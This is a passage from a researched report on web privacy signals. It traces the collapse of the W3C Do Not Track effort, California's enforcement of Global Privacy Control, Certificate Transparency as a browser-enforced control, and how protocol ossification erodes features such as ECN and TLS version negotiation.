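Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported the June Draft. David Singer of Apple thought the DAA's definition was too loose and departed substantially from the group's earlier work. Browser makers had given users a switch labelled Do Not Track, so a definition that made the switch do nothing would have embarrassed them.

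The memorandum is weakest on adoption. Several participants had warned that few advertising companies would implement the June Draft. The chairs answered that browser makers supported it and that browsers mattered to adoption. But browsers only had to send the signal, and the companies that would have to honour it mostly opposed the draft.

### Exits and the October poll

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had argued for strict limits on tracking, resigned in July 2013, saying there was no viable path to consensus. Swire left in August for a government appointment. The DAA withdrew by letter in September. AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits 'Do Not Track' Group* includes the full text.

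Lou Mastria, the DAA's managing director, wrote in the letter that after two years the group had still not defined "tracking", the harm it wanted to prevent or the effect of a user's choice. He accused Swire of abandoning the W3C's normal procedure to reject the DAA's text, and repeated an earlier objection that the W3C was designed for technical questions, not public policy. Mastria also quoted Mayer, who disagreed with the DAA on almost every point of substance but had called the group's way of working "the absence of process". The DAA said it would start its own work on browser signals, though some of its member associations, including the IAB, stayed in the W3C group.

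The W3C then asked participants whether to continue. Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* reported that 43 people or organisations responded between 18 September and 9 October, and 66 did not. A small majority of respondents wanted to go on in some form, but they made up only about a fifth of all participants. Nearly half of respondents had no confidence in the process. Brookman, by then a co-chair, warned that if the group disbanded, browsers would block more third-party content and trackers would turn to methods that users could not detect or control.

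The group continued but shrank. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an association of advertising companies, withdrew about three years after the work began. The NAI's *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C "Do Not Track" Process* said that participation had fallen from nearly 70 companies, associations, advocacy groups and experts to barely a dozen individuals. The NAI predicted that few companies would adopt a standard written by those who remained. The prediction was correct, partly because the NAI itself had left.

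### The cost of honouring the signal

Later studies disagree widely about how much revenue depends on tracking. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) found that a publisher earned only about 4% more from an advertisement when the visitor's cookie was available. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out through the DAA's programme brought in 52% less than those shown to comparable users. However, these advertisements made up only 0.23% of all advertisements shown.

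The number of DNT users mattered so much because the loss in total revenue is roughly the share of users who send the signal multiplied by the fall in revenue from each of them.

| Share of users with DNT on | Total loss if each brings in 52% less | Total loss if each brings in 4% less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 13% | 1% |
| 50% | 26% | 2% |

These figures assume that all users are otherwise worth the same and that advertisers do not move their spending to people who can still be targeted. The studies describe the advertising market of the 2010s and did not measure the effect of DNT itself. Still, on the higher estimate, opt-outs would have cost almost nothing at the DAA's usual rate but more than a tenth of revenue at the rate Zaneis reported. On the lower estimate, publishers could have honoured DNT for half their users and lost very little revenue. Companies whose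 main product was targeting had more to lose than publishers under either estimate.

### Delay, exit and the scope of the work

Consensus rules can favour participants who benefit from delay. According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2017), the group's policy was to choose the option with the "least substantiated objections". A participant who disliked the likely result therefore had a reason to keep raising detailed objections, and the group had to consider each one. While the work continued, advertising companies could keep tracking people who sent DNT and truthfully say that no standard defined how they should respond. Privacy advocates gained nothing until the group finished. The group's first charter ran only to July 2012, but W3C repeatedly extended the work into 2018.

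The chairs limited how long the dispute could delay a decision. In July 2013, they chose between the texts 13 days after announcing the choice, and they refused to consider proposals that merely restated what they had rejected. The DAA lost the argument under the W3C's rules. But adoption was voluntary, so the DAA's members could leave without changing anything, and the W3C group lost many of the companies it needed to honour the signal.

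The industry's conduct is consistent with deliberate stalling but does not prove it. The DAA had expected to support browser signals within nine months, later backed a text that required less than its own programme, and left when the chairs rejected that text. But the rapid growth in DNT signals gave companies a genuine reason to change their minds, and Internet Explorer 10's default gave them grounds to doubt that those signals reflected real choices. Advocates also would not give way on identifiers, and Mayer resigned before the DAA did.

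The DAA blamed the scope of the work, and this explanation has some merit. Engineers can test whether two programs exchange a header correctly, but no test can settle how much privacy is worth a given loss of revenue. The working group invited accountants and a security expert to explain how long companies needed to keep records, but participants still disagreed.

However, the scope was partly workable. The remaining participants eventually agreed on a definition of tracking, which appears in both final documents, although agreement was easier after so many opponents had left. The 2017 charter also dropped the plan to prescribe how sites should respect a user's preference, and focused the group on the header and whether it could help sites obtain consent under European law. Adoption still did not follow. DNT already had a poor reputation by then, so this was not a clean test, but it suggests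 that a narrower scope would not have been enough. The companies that would have had to honour the signal were better off without a standard, and the W3C could not impose one.

### Few sites honoured it

Hoyt names Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest as well-known sites that honoured DNT. Twitter stopped in May 2017 because no industry standard had emerged. By 2020, Reddit had also stopped, giving much the same reason. The lack of an agreed duty to respond had become a justification for ignoring the signal, even for companies that had previously honoured it without a standard.

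EFF's browser extension Privacy Badger gave third parties a small incentive to respect DNT. It blocked those that appeared to track users but unblocked any that published a promise to respect the signal. Hoyt found little sign that advertisers made such a promise, probably because too few people used the extension for its blocking to matter.

Most major browser makers had also implemented only part of the specification. The *Preference Expression* document let a site ask a user for an exception and store the answer in the browser. By 2018, all the major browsers could send the header, but only Microsoft's supported exceptions. The compliance document was intended for browsers that could implement the whole specification, so even a site willing to comply could argue that the document did not apply to signals from most major browsers.

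The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. In the announcement, Jia (2019) wrote that "adoption has not proceeded". Participants had difficulty agreeing on whom to blame in the final document. An early draft cited the small number of W3C members willing to implement the standard. Seltzer, the W3C's strategy lead, suggested also naming unwilling sites and browser makers that had stopped development. Fielding then wrote a version that cited a general lack of deployment and, in particular, a lack of planned support from browsers. The published text cites a lack of planned support among browsers, third parties and "the ecosystem at large".

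Apple removed DNT from Safari in March 2019. So few people sent the header that it could help trackers tell one browser from another and make its senders easier to follow. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in February 2025 and directed users to Global Privacy Control, a newer signal with legal backing in some places. Browser makers had meanwhile begun to restrict tracking in ways that did not depend on trackers' cooperation. Safari limited third-party cookies, Firefox added similar protections in September 2019, and Microsoft included tracking prevention in its new Edge browser in January 2020.

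### The ruling against LinkedIn

The main sign that DNT could carry legal weight came after the W3C had abandoned it. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued LinkedIn, which told users on its website that it did not respond to DNT signals. In August 2023, the Regional Court of Berlin prohibited LinkedIn from making this statement. The court held that users could validly object to data processing through a browser setting, so the statement was misleading because it implied that the signal had no legal significance.

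The ruling relied on Article 21(5) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which allows people to object by automated means using technical specifications. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, a blog post from a company that took part in the W3C group, had cited the same article as a legal basis for a browser signal. On this reasoning, the law creates the duty to respond, so a site has that duty even though the industry never agreed on a standard.

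The decision, by a regional court, concerned what LinkedIn told its users and was narrower than a general order to honour DNT. The court did not write the detailed rules on collection and retention that the working group had failed to settle. The decision came a decade after the DAA left the group. By then, Safari no longer sent the header and most sites had long ignored it.

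## Global Privacy Control and Certificate Transparency: controls backed by law and by browsers

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal that asks websites not to sell or share the user's personal data. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Both took hold where P3P and Do Not Track (DNT) had failed. California penalises companies that ignore GPC, and the main browsers refuse to open a website whose certificate lacks evidence of logging. Almost every website now meets the logging rule, but many still ignore GPC.

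### A header almost identical to Do Not Track

When a user turns GPC on, the browser adds one line to every request:

`Sec-GPC: 1`

Unlike DNT, GPC has no value for accepting tracking, so a browser with the setting off sends nothing. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, point out that this gives trackers less information for recognising a particular browser. A site can also publish a small file declaring that it honours GPC, though the declaration is unverified, like a P3P policy. More than 385,000 sites had published one by August 2026, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a design review.

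GPC restricts sites less than many of DNT's supporters wanted. A site that honours it must not sell the user's data, share it with other parties or use it to target advertisements across contexts. But the site can still profile visitors from what they do on it. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), a working draft, lists Justin Brookman, a former co-chair of the DNT group, among its editors.

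During the design review, a member of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group asked how GPC was functionally different from DNT. A colleague replied that GPC was directly attached to a law.

### What California law added

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018, gives Californians the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information. According to *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026), the law covers a business that earns at least $25 million a year, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 Californians a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling Californians' data.

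DNT's working group had argued for years about what "tracking" meant. The CCPA instead defines selling as passing personal information to a third party for money or anything else of value. Zimmeck and colleagues give the example of a site that installs a free analytics tool and lets its maker see visitors' IP addresses. The site is selling data because it receives statistics in return. Sharing means passing on information for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses, whether or not anyone pays. The opt-out doesn't cover data passed to a contractor that handles it only on the site's behalf, under a contract that forbids other uses.

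California has required businesses to comply with GPC since January 2021. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a draft amendment to the existing rules, sets out the duty. Suppose a shopper turns on GPC and logs in to an online store whose account settings allow it to sell her data. The store must stop selling and sharing data linked to her browser and her account, including offline. It may tell her that the signal conflicts with her settings and ask for her consent, but it must follow the signal unless she consents. If she later logs in from a device without GPC, the store cannot treat the missing signal as consent. It must also show on its website whether it has processed her opt-out.

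The draft also addresses the dispute over default settings that damaged DNT's credibility. It requires whoever provides the signal to make clear to users that it is meant to opt them out. Brave and DuckDuckGo turn GPC on by default, so this requirement concerns what a browser tells users more than who changed the setting.

An earlier California law suggests that an enforceable duty made the difference. In 2013, the state required websites to disclose how they responded to DNT, but not to respect it, and most sites went on ignoring the signal. The CCPA imposed a duty to act, which the state's attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, can enforce.

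### Enforcement from Sephora to Polaris

According to Wikipedia, the attorney general announced on 24 August 2022 that the cosmetics retailer Sephora had paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that it failed to process GPC opt-outs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, says the settlement established that ignoring GPC violates the CCPA, but no court ruled on the question.

California's later cases include some in which the signal was only one of several opt-out problems:

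| Company | Date | Penalty | Opt-out problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not process GPC |
| Healthline | 2025 | $1.55 million | Did not honour opt-outs |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not process GPC |
| Disney | Early 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied opt-outs only to some devices or services |
| Ford | Early 2026 | $375,703 | Made people confirm opt-outs by email |
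| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.10 million | Had no effective opt-out from tracking |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Did not honour opt-out signals |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not process opt-out signals |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Used trackers that ignored opt-out signals |

All nine companies settled or agreed to the orders against them. The penalties total about $13.8 million but also cover other failings, such as inaccurate privacy notices. A larger settlement with General Motors, for $12.75 million in May 2026, concerned data from connected cars.

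Several of these companies' opt-outs did not work. Tractor Supply's "Do Not Sell" link led to a form that did not affect the site's advertising trackers, according to RiskTemplate (2026). Disney's opt-outs did not reach every device and service linked to the same account, according to the National Law Review. Cooley (2026) reported that the Disney case grew out of an investigation of streaming services that the attorney general began in 2024. Mondaq reported that Ford also had to audit its trackers and ensure that it processed opt-out signals.

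The recent orders also require companies to keep checking their own systems. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) describes an order requiring the company to list its trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter. According to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), Hertz must test opt-outs on different browsers and mobile platforms and report how many opt-outs came from browser signals. For companies this large, the repeated testing may change behaviour more than the fine does.

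CalPrivacy went further with Filson, a clothing retailer that showed it could not pay a multimillion-dollar fine. The agency fined Filson $217,987 and gave it 30 days to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies. Filson can resume only when it can certify that it complies with the order's audit, testing and training requirements.

The Polaris case shows how one ignored signal can become many violations. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, explains that some of the vehicle maker's trackers sent a visitor's browser to one advertising company, which then caused the browser to send data to others. CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit. It also saw that clicking the site's "Decline All" button triggered a Meta tracker. Minnesota, which had investigated jointly with California, reached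 its own $150,000 settlement (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris*, 2026). This was the first action under Minnesota's privacy law.

Colorado has required compliance with GPC since July 2024, Connecticut since January 2025, New Jersey since July 2025 and Oregon since January 2026. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint search for businesses that ignored GPC, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*.

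### The duty on browsers from 2027

From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires any business that develops or maintains a browser to let users send an opt-out signal. Firefox already had a GPC setting when the law passed in 2025, but Chrome did not. Many users already send the signal. Amazon reported about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC on, although one person can account for many requests.

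As with DNT, complying with GPC will cost companies more as more people use it, so a company that could honour it cheaply in 2025 may have more reason to evade it in 2027.

California is also tightening the rules for recipients. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a rulemaking that would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to honour opt-out signals before they deploy trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

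### How many sites comply

Nobody has a reliable compliance rate for the whole web, because outsiders cannot see everything a site does with data. Researchers therefore look for visible traces such as the privacy string, a short code in which a site records a user's choice for advertising scripts to read. The IAB, the advertising trade association that took part in the DNT dispute, developed two formats for these strings, the US Privacy string and the newer Global Privacy Platform string.

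In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) crawled 11,708 sites and checked whether four privacy strings showed an opt-out when GPC was on. Aziz and Wilson note that about 12% of sites had the newer IAB string, and only 15% of those set it correctly. Several studies found that about half the sites with the older string failed to set it to an opt-out.

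In the newest measurement, Aziz and Wilson crawled 7,896 popular domains four times between August and November 2025 from internet addresses in California, visiting the homepage and up to five internal pages on each site. They did not opt out in the first crawl. In the second they sent GPC, in the third they used the sites' consent banners, and in the fourth they inserted opt-out strings directly into the pages. To avoid counting contractors as violators, they looked only at companies that publishers had publicly listed as authorised sellers of their advertising space, and at other domains those companies owned.

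The newer string appeared on 15.4% of sites and the older one on 17.6%, but 82.7% of the advertising companies in the data never received either. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced the number of advertising resources that pages loaded, including tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit).

The 82.7% figure overstates how often the user's choice failed to reach advertisers, because a browser with GPC on also sends the header directly to advertisers whose content it loads. The small change in loading is more troubling, but it does not prove a violation in each case, because a site can lawfully load an advertisement based on the page's content, and the CCPA does not cover every site in the sample.

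Other studies find some effect. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (Rasaii et al., 2025) found that GPC reduced persistent tracking cookies by 30%, and that rejecting the consent banner could remove another 32% on later visits. An average of about 12 such cookies per domain remained. The auditing company webXray found that most of the popular sites it tested still tracked users who had opted out, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. WebXray benefits from finding privacy violations because it sells its tool to lawyers looking for them, but its result broadly agrees with the academic crawls.

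*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance with GPC as improving steadily but slowly. Legal penalties have made GPC harder to ignore than DNT, but honouring it is still not standard practice.

### Why the signal still fails

Many sites leave opt-outs to consent-management software, which is supposed to detect GPC, record the choice in a string and restrict trackers. Each site has to connect that software correctly to every advertising service it uses. The IAB has never published a complete working implementation of its strings, and Aziz and Wilson found sites whose two strings were inconsistent. A company can buy consent software, display a banner and still send data to advertisers because one tracker has the wrong setting.

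A site can also send data to an advertiser from its own server, for example through Meta's Conversions API. GPC doesn't affect this transfer unless the site also applies the user's choice on its server. Neither the user's browser nor a researcher's crawler can detect the transfer, but a regulator can demand records of it.

Confusion does not explain every failure. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked state regulators to pursue companies that selectively ignored opt-outs, as Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion* reported. European experience also suggests that a legal duty alone does not ensure compliance. In studies that Aziz and Wilson reviewed, between 40% and 92% of websites set tracking cookies before getting the consent that European law required.

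### GPC under European law

California lets companies sell data until a person objects, while EU law generally requires consent before a site tracks someone for behavioural advertising. Zimmeck and colleagues conclude that people can use GPC to refuse or withdraw consent, and in some cases to object to processing that does not rely on consent. Although several of them helped develop GPC, they acknowledge that it fits European law poorly.

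GPC cannot express consent, and sites cannot infer consent when the signal is missing. If someone clicks "accept" on a banner while sending GPC, it is legally unclear which choice counts. Sites can keep showing banners to people who send the signal, and even sites that honor it may need a banner for uses it does not cover, such as tracking visitors within the site. A payment company that uses data to detect fraud may be able to override a person's objection.

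In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR, which would require technical standards for expressing people's privacy choices. These signals would have to be able to give consent as well as refuse it, so GPC alone would not be enough. The W3C is also not a recognised European standards body. In October 2026, the Technical Architecture Group supported GPC but worried that its close ties to US law, which gave it force in California, and the lack of a way to extend the signal could limit adoption elsewhere.

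### The DigiNotar break-in

Certificate Transparency deals with fraudulent website certificates. When a browser connects securely to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file stating that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. An attacker who breaks into one authority can therefore impersonate websites that have never used that authority.

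This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Intruders issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains that was used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The false Google certificate came to light in August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites were supposed to use. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt in September. Most other website owners had no comparable way to learn that an authority had issued a certificate in their name.

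### How the logs work

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), who worked at Google, set out a solution in *Certificate Transparency*. Certificates go into public logs that anyone can read and that operators can add to but not secretly alter. Suppose a bank orders a new certificate:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
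3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the bank.
4. When a customer visits the bank's site, the browser checks that the timestamps carry valid signatures from logs it accepts.
5. Monitoring services read the logs and can alert the bank to any certificate it did not order.

A structure called a Merkle tree makes tampering detectable. The log calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each certificate. It then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any certificate would change that final hash. To prove that one certificate belongs to a log of a billion, the operator supplies only about 30 hashes, because 30 rounds of doubling reach just over a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

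The logs make it hard to use a false certificate without leaving public evidence, provided that browsers require the timestamps and somebody reads the logs. They do not stop an authority from issuing one.

### From voluntary logging to refusal

Google introduced the requirement in stages, starting with a mild penalty. From 2015, if the authority had not logged a newly issued "extended validation" certificate, an expensive type with stricter identity checks, Chrome still opened the site but no longer showed the company's name in the address bar.

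In September 2015, Google found in Certificate Transparency logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec's first review found 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google quickly found more in the logs. Sleevi (2015) reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that a further review found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After further failures, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business in 2017.

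Chrome then extended the requirement to every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. It would show a full-page warning instead of opening a site with an unlogged certificate. Apple imposed a similar rule in October 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop in February 2025.

Before Chrome's general rule took effect, logging was common but far from universal. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) found that 33% of the secure connections they observed supported Certificate Transparency. Let's Encrypt, a very large free certificate authority, began adding timestamps to its certificates in March 2018, a month before Chrome's deadline.

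The share is now close to 100% for sites that open normally in Chrome. Certificates issued before the deadline were exempt, but the last of them expired by 2021. The main exception is private certificates, such as those a company installs on its own computers for internal sites.

Most website owners had to do nothing, because a relatively small number of certificate authorities changed their systems and their customers received compliant certificates at the next renewal. An authority that refused would have sold certificates that did not work in the most popular browser.

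### The logs today

Chrome now requires two timestamps for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for longer ones, from at least two log operators. This limits the damage if one log fails or its operator cheats. In 2021, one wrong bit in a log run by DigiCert left the log's records permanently inconsistent with a hash it had already signed, so the log had to stop accepting certificates.

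The logs are also getting more expensive to run. The maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029, so authorities will issue and log many more of them. Operators have been moving to a format that stores a log as simple files, which are cheaper to serve. Let's Encrypt scheduled its older-format logs to shut down in February 2026.

Logging also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare did not notice until September 2025, although certificates had appeared in public logs. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome and Firefox did not.

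### A penalty later or a refusal now

Legal and browser enforcement differ most in how quickly they affect a company. California's order against Polaris covers conduct from July 2023 to April 2026, and the company could keep earning money from the data throughout. A website with an unlogged certificate loses visitors immediately, without a regulator having to investigate.

Refusing to load sites worked for certificates because a browser can verify a certificate's timestamp immediately and the website cannot forge it. Internet Explorer also blocked cookies that lacked a P3P policy, but sites wrote those policies themselves, and many sent meaningless ones. A browser that refused to load sites that ignored GPC would have a similar problem, because it could check whether a site had published a file promising compliance but not what the site did with data on its servers. Browsers can block known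 trackers without anyone's cooperation, but this replaces the GPC signal and doesn't make sites honor it.

The difference in compliance reflects financial incentives as well as the means of enforcement. Logging a certificate costs a certificate authority little and does not reduce its sales, whereas honouring GPC can reduce a site's advertising revenue. Browser makers might have met much stronger resistance if logging had threatened the authorities' main source of income.

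Legal enforcement depends on how many cases regulators can pursue. Checking whether a site responds to GPC is fairly easy, but building a case takes lawyers and technical investigators. The same two CalPrivacy technologists assisted with both the FedEx and Hertz cases, which the agency announced a week apart. With nine penalties in just over four years, most companies have little reason to expect one. Orders like Filson's could have a stronger effect, because the company loses the disputed business until it complies.

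Gatekeeper refusal requires almost nothing from regulators, but it gives a few browser makers power over everyone else. Google decides which logs and certificate authorities Chrome accepts, and also runs its own logs and certificate authority. Its rules also put the names in every publicly trusted certificate on public record, including names of internal systems that companies might prefer to keep private. Website owners had no vote on these rules. Chrome's rule is easy to defend because it protects users, but it also protected Google, whose domains were targets in both the DigiNotar and Symantec cases. Google had less commercial reason to add GPC to Chrome, since it earns most of its money from advertising, and California had to require browser makers to offer the signal.

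## Protocol ossification: how unused features stop working

Companies that ignored Do Not Track had money at stake, but a feature can also disappear when nobody opposes it. Engineers call this ossification, which happens when a protocol can no longer change because deployed equipment rejects features it has rarely had to handle. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170, Internet Architecture Board), Thomson and Pauly (2021) attribute many such failures to mistakes, neglect and decisions made without enough context.

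The best-measured cases involve features that move or protect data, not oversight features. But an optional control often has to pass through the same kinds of equipment, and people may use it much less often.

### How an extension stops working

Protocol designers usually leave room for later additions, for example by reserving spare values in a field or allowing a list to grow. They often tell implementers to ignore any item they don't recognise. At first there are no new items, so nothing tests whether products follow this rule.

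Suppose a specification reserves a field for future use, and for ten years every program sets it to 0. A firewall developer records some traffic, sees only zeros and writes a rule that treats any other value as an error. The firewall works, and thousands of companies buy it. Then a browser maker introduces a feature that sets the field to 1. Some firewalls reset the field to 0, so the feature has no effect. Others discard the message, so the page does not load. Users blame the browser, because the page opened before the update and still opens in a rival browser.

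Sullivan writes in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that developers of network devices often test against the traffic they see. An error in handling a future version breaks nothing until that version exists, and by then replacing the faulty products can take years. Even a rare failure can stop adoption. Thomson and Pauly point out that implementers are far less likely to add an extension if it makes their product less reliable than others.

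### TCP options

TCP is the protocol that splits data into packets and resends any that go missing. Each packet's header has space for options, which two computers can use to agree on improvements. *MUST, SHOULD, DON'T CARE* (2020), a study of how closely TCP software follows its specification, cites a 2011 experiment that compared the options one computer sent with those another received. Something had tampered with the options on 25% of the paths.

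The damage from blocking a TCP option depends on what happens to the connection afterward. Multipath TCP lets a phone use Wi-Fi and a mobile network for the same connection. If a middlebox blocks the option, the connection continues as ordinary TCP, so developers can offer the feature wherever it works. TCP Fast Open saves time by sending data in the first packet, but it depends on networks accepting the extension almost everywhere. Thomson and Pauly report that the very few paths that rejected it were enough to prevent its deployment.

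A fallback therefore helps a new feature spread, but it also hides the feature's loss. That is acceptable when the feature is a faster phone connection. But if a user's opt-out were lost in the same way, the user would still believe it was in force.

### Explicit Congestion Notification

When packets reach a router faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue, and the router discards some if the queue fills up. Senders treat the missing packets as a reason to slow down. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which the IETF standardised in 2001, lets the router mark packets instead of discarding them:

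1. The two computers agree to use ECN when they open a connection.
2. The sender sets a two-bit field in each data packet to show that it supports ECN.
3. A congested router changes the field to a value that means "congestion experienced" and forwards the packet.
4. The recipient reports the mark, and the sender slows down.

Any device on the path can defeat Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) by resetting the ECN field to zero, which engineers call bleaching. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Fresh Look at ECN Traversal in the Wild* that a single bleaching device on a path removes the benefit.

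Web servers took about 15 years to support ECN widely. The figures below come from the history in *ECN with QUIC* (Sander, Kunze and colleagues, 2023), except the last row, which comes from Lim and colleagues. The samples differ, so small changes between rows mean little.

| Year | Web servers that agreed to use ECN |
|---|---|
| 2004 | About 2% |
| 2008 | About 1% |
| 2011 | About 15% |
| 2014 | 56% |
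| 2018 | 79% |
| 2021–22 | 86% |

Default settings probably explain most of the rise, since few website owners would have looked for this option. Linux and Apple's operating systems came to accept ECN when another computer requested it. Lim and colleagues report that these systems did not request it themselves by default, whereas Windows Server did both from its 2012 version. Although most servers were ready for ECN, the researchers found that 87.6% of TCP connections in a day of traffic on a university network never requested it.

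*Measuring Explicit Congestion Notification* (2025), by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, found the same problem in ordinary browsers, which it tested through online advertisements. Only 2–3% of clients requested ECN between February and August 2025. On 29 August, 31.5% of the connections that requested it lost the marks, so ECN worked for only about 1.5% of the 18 million clients tested that day. APNIC found the low request rate odd because Apple had reportedly switched ECN on years earlier. It suspects that some home and mobile equipment deletes the requests.

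The newest figures are better, at least for one browser. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 23 July 2026) reports that ECN worked on about 60% of Firefox's connections over QUIC, which can replace TCP. About 38% had their marks removed, and on about 2% the marked packets never arrived. These figures cover packets that Firefox sends. A test version of Firefox gave the first results for packets arriving from servers, and fewer than 5% of connections carried any ECN marking. Most web traffic flows in that direction, so it still benefits little from ECN.

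Researchers measuring from data centres see much less bleaching. *The State of ECN Adoption in the Internet* (Zeynali, Eminov and Albakour, 2026) traced more than 52 million paths from seven Amazon cloud servers. *Endpoint support*, a page of the study's results from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, puts bleaching at 4.3% of these traces. Such measurements largely miss the home and mobile networks that Firefox users depend on. The Firefox figure may also include servers that never report marks, because a sender that gets no report cannot easily tell whether the network or the server is responsible.

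Ossification is only part of ECN's history. A company gains little from adopting ECN if others don't. The same is true of L4S, a newer system that uses ECN to keep delays very short for applications such as cloud gaming. *Understanding performance in a partial L4S deployment* (Sarpkaya, Fund and Panwar, 2024) explains that L4S delivers its full benefit only if both ends of a connection and the most congested router support it. Some network operators now have a commercial reason to preserve ECN marks. *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* (Livingood, 2026) describes lessons from the first large deployment.

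### Loss along a path

A field can often fail to arrive even if most equipment handles it correctly. If each of *n* intermediaries preserves the field with probability *r*, and their failures are independent, it arrives with probability *rⁿ*.

| Chance that each intermediary preserves the field | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

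For the field to survive ten intermediaries 99% of the time, each of them has to preserve it about 99.9% of the time.

The ECN measurements show this effect on real networks. Excluding providers that bleached the field by policy, Lim and colleagues found that only 1,112 of 129,252 routers (0.9%) altered it improperly, but those routers affected 4.2% of the paths. The formula gives the same loss for a path of five routers. Many real paths are longer, so the formula predicts more loss than the researchers found. One likely reason is that faulty routers are concentrated in certain networks and do not fail independently.

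This concentration also makes the average a poor guide for any one user. In APNIC's data, connections from O2's British broadband network lost their marks almost every time, while several other networks lost 0.2% or less. Resending the packet does not help an O2 customer, because it is likely to pass through the same equipment.

### How TLS 1.3 came to imitate TLS 1.2

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Its designers planned for new versions by having the browser send the number of the newest version it supports and the server reply with the newest version that both support. A server that supports only TLS 1.2 should therefore reply "1.2" to a browser offering TLS 1.3, and the connection should continue.

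Some servers disconnected when a browser offered a newer version of TLS than they supported. Browser makers had met this problem when they introduced TLS 1.2, and had worked around it by retrying failed connections with older versions. An attacker could therefore cause a failure on purpose to push the browser back to an old, weak version. In October 2014, researchers published POODLE, a serious attack on the oldest of these versions, and browser makers later removed the retries. But when engineers tested TLS 1.3 in 2016, more than 3% of servers in many of their scans still failed to handle the new version number.

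Getting these servers fixed was difficult. *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, a set of slides on the problem, quotes Cisco as saying it could do nothing about devices past their last day of support. PayPal replied that the issue was outside its programme for reporting security flaws.

The working group abandoned the original mechanism. Browsers would instead put TLS 1.2's number in the old field and list the versions they supported in an extension, which older servers ignored. This worked with most servers, but middleboxes caused more failures when Chrome and Firefox began trials with real users in February 2017. Some middleboxes relied on fields that earlier versions always contained but TLS 1.3 had removed as unnecessary.

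In late 2017, engineers put several of the old fields back, which made a new TLS 1.3 connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session. Rescorla (2017), in *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, compared the versions by having about 160,000 copies of Firefox try each one. The other rows in the table come from Sullivan.

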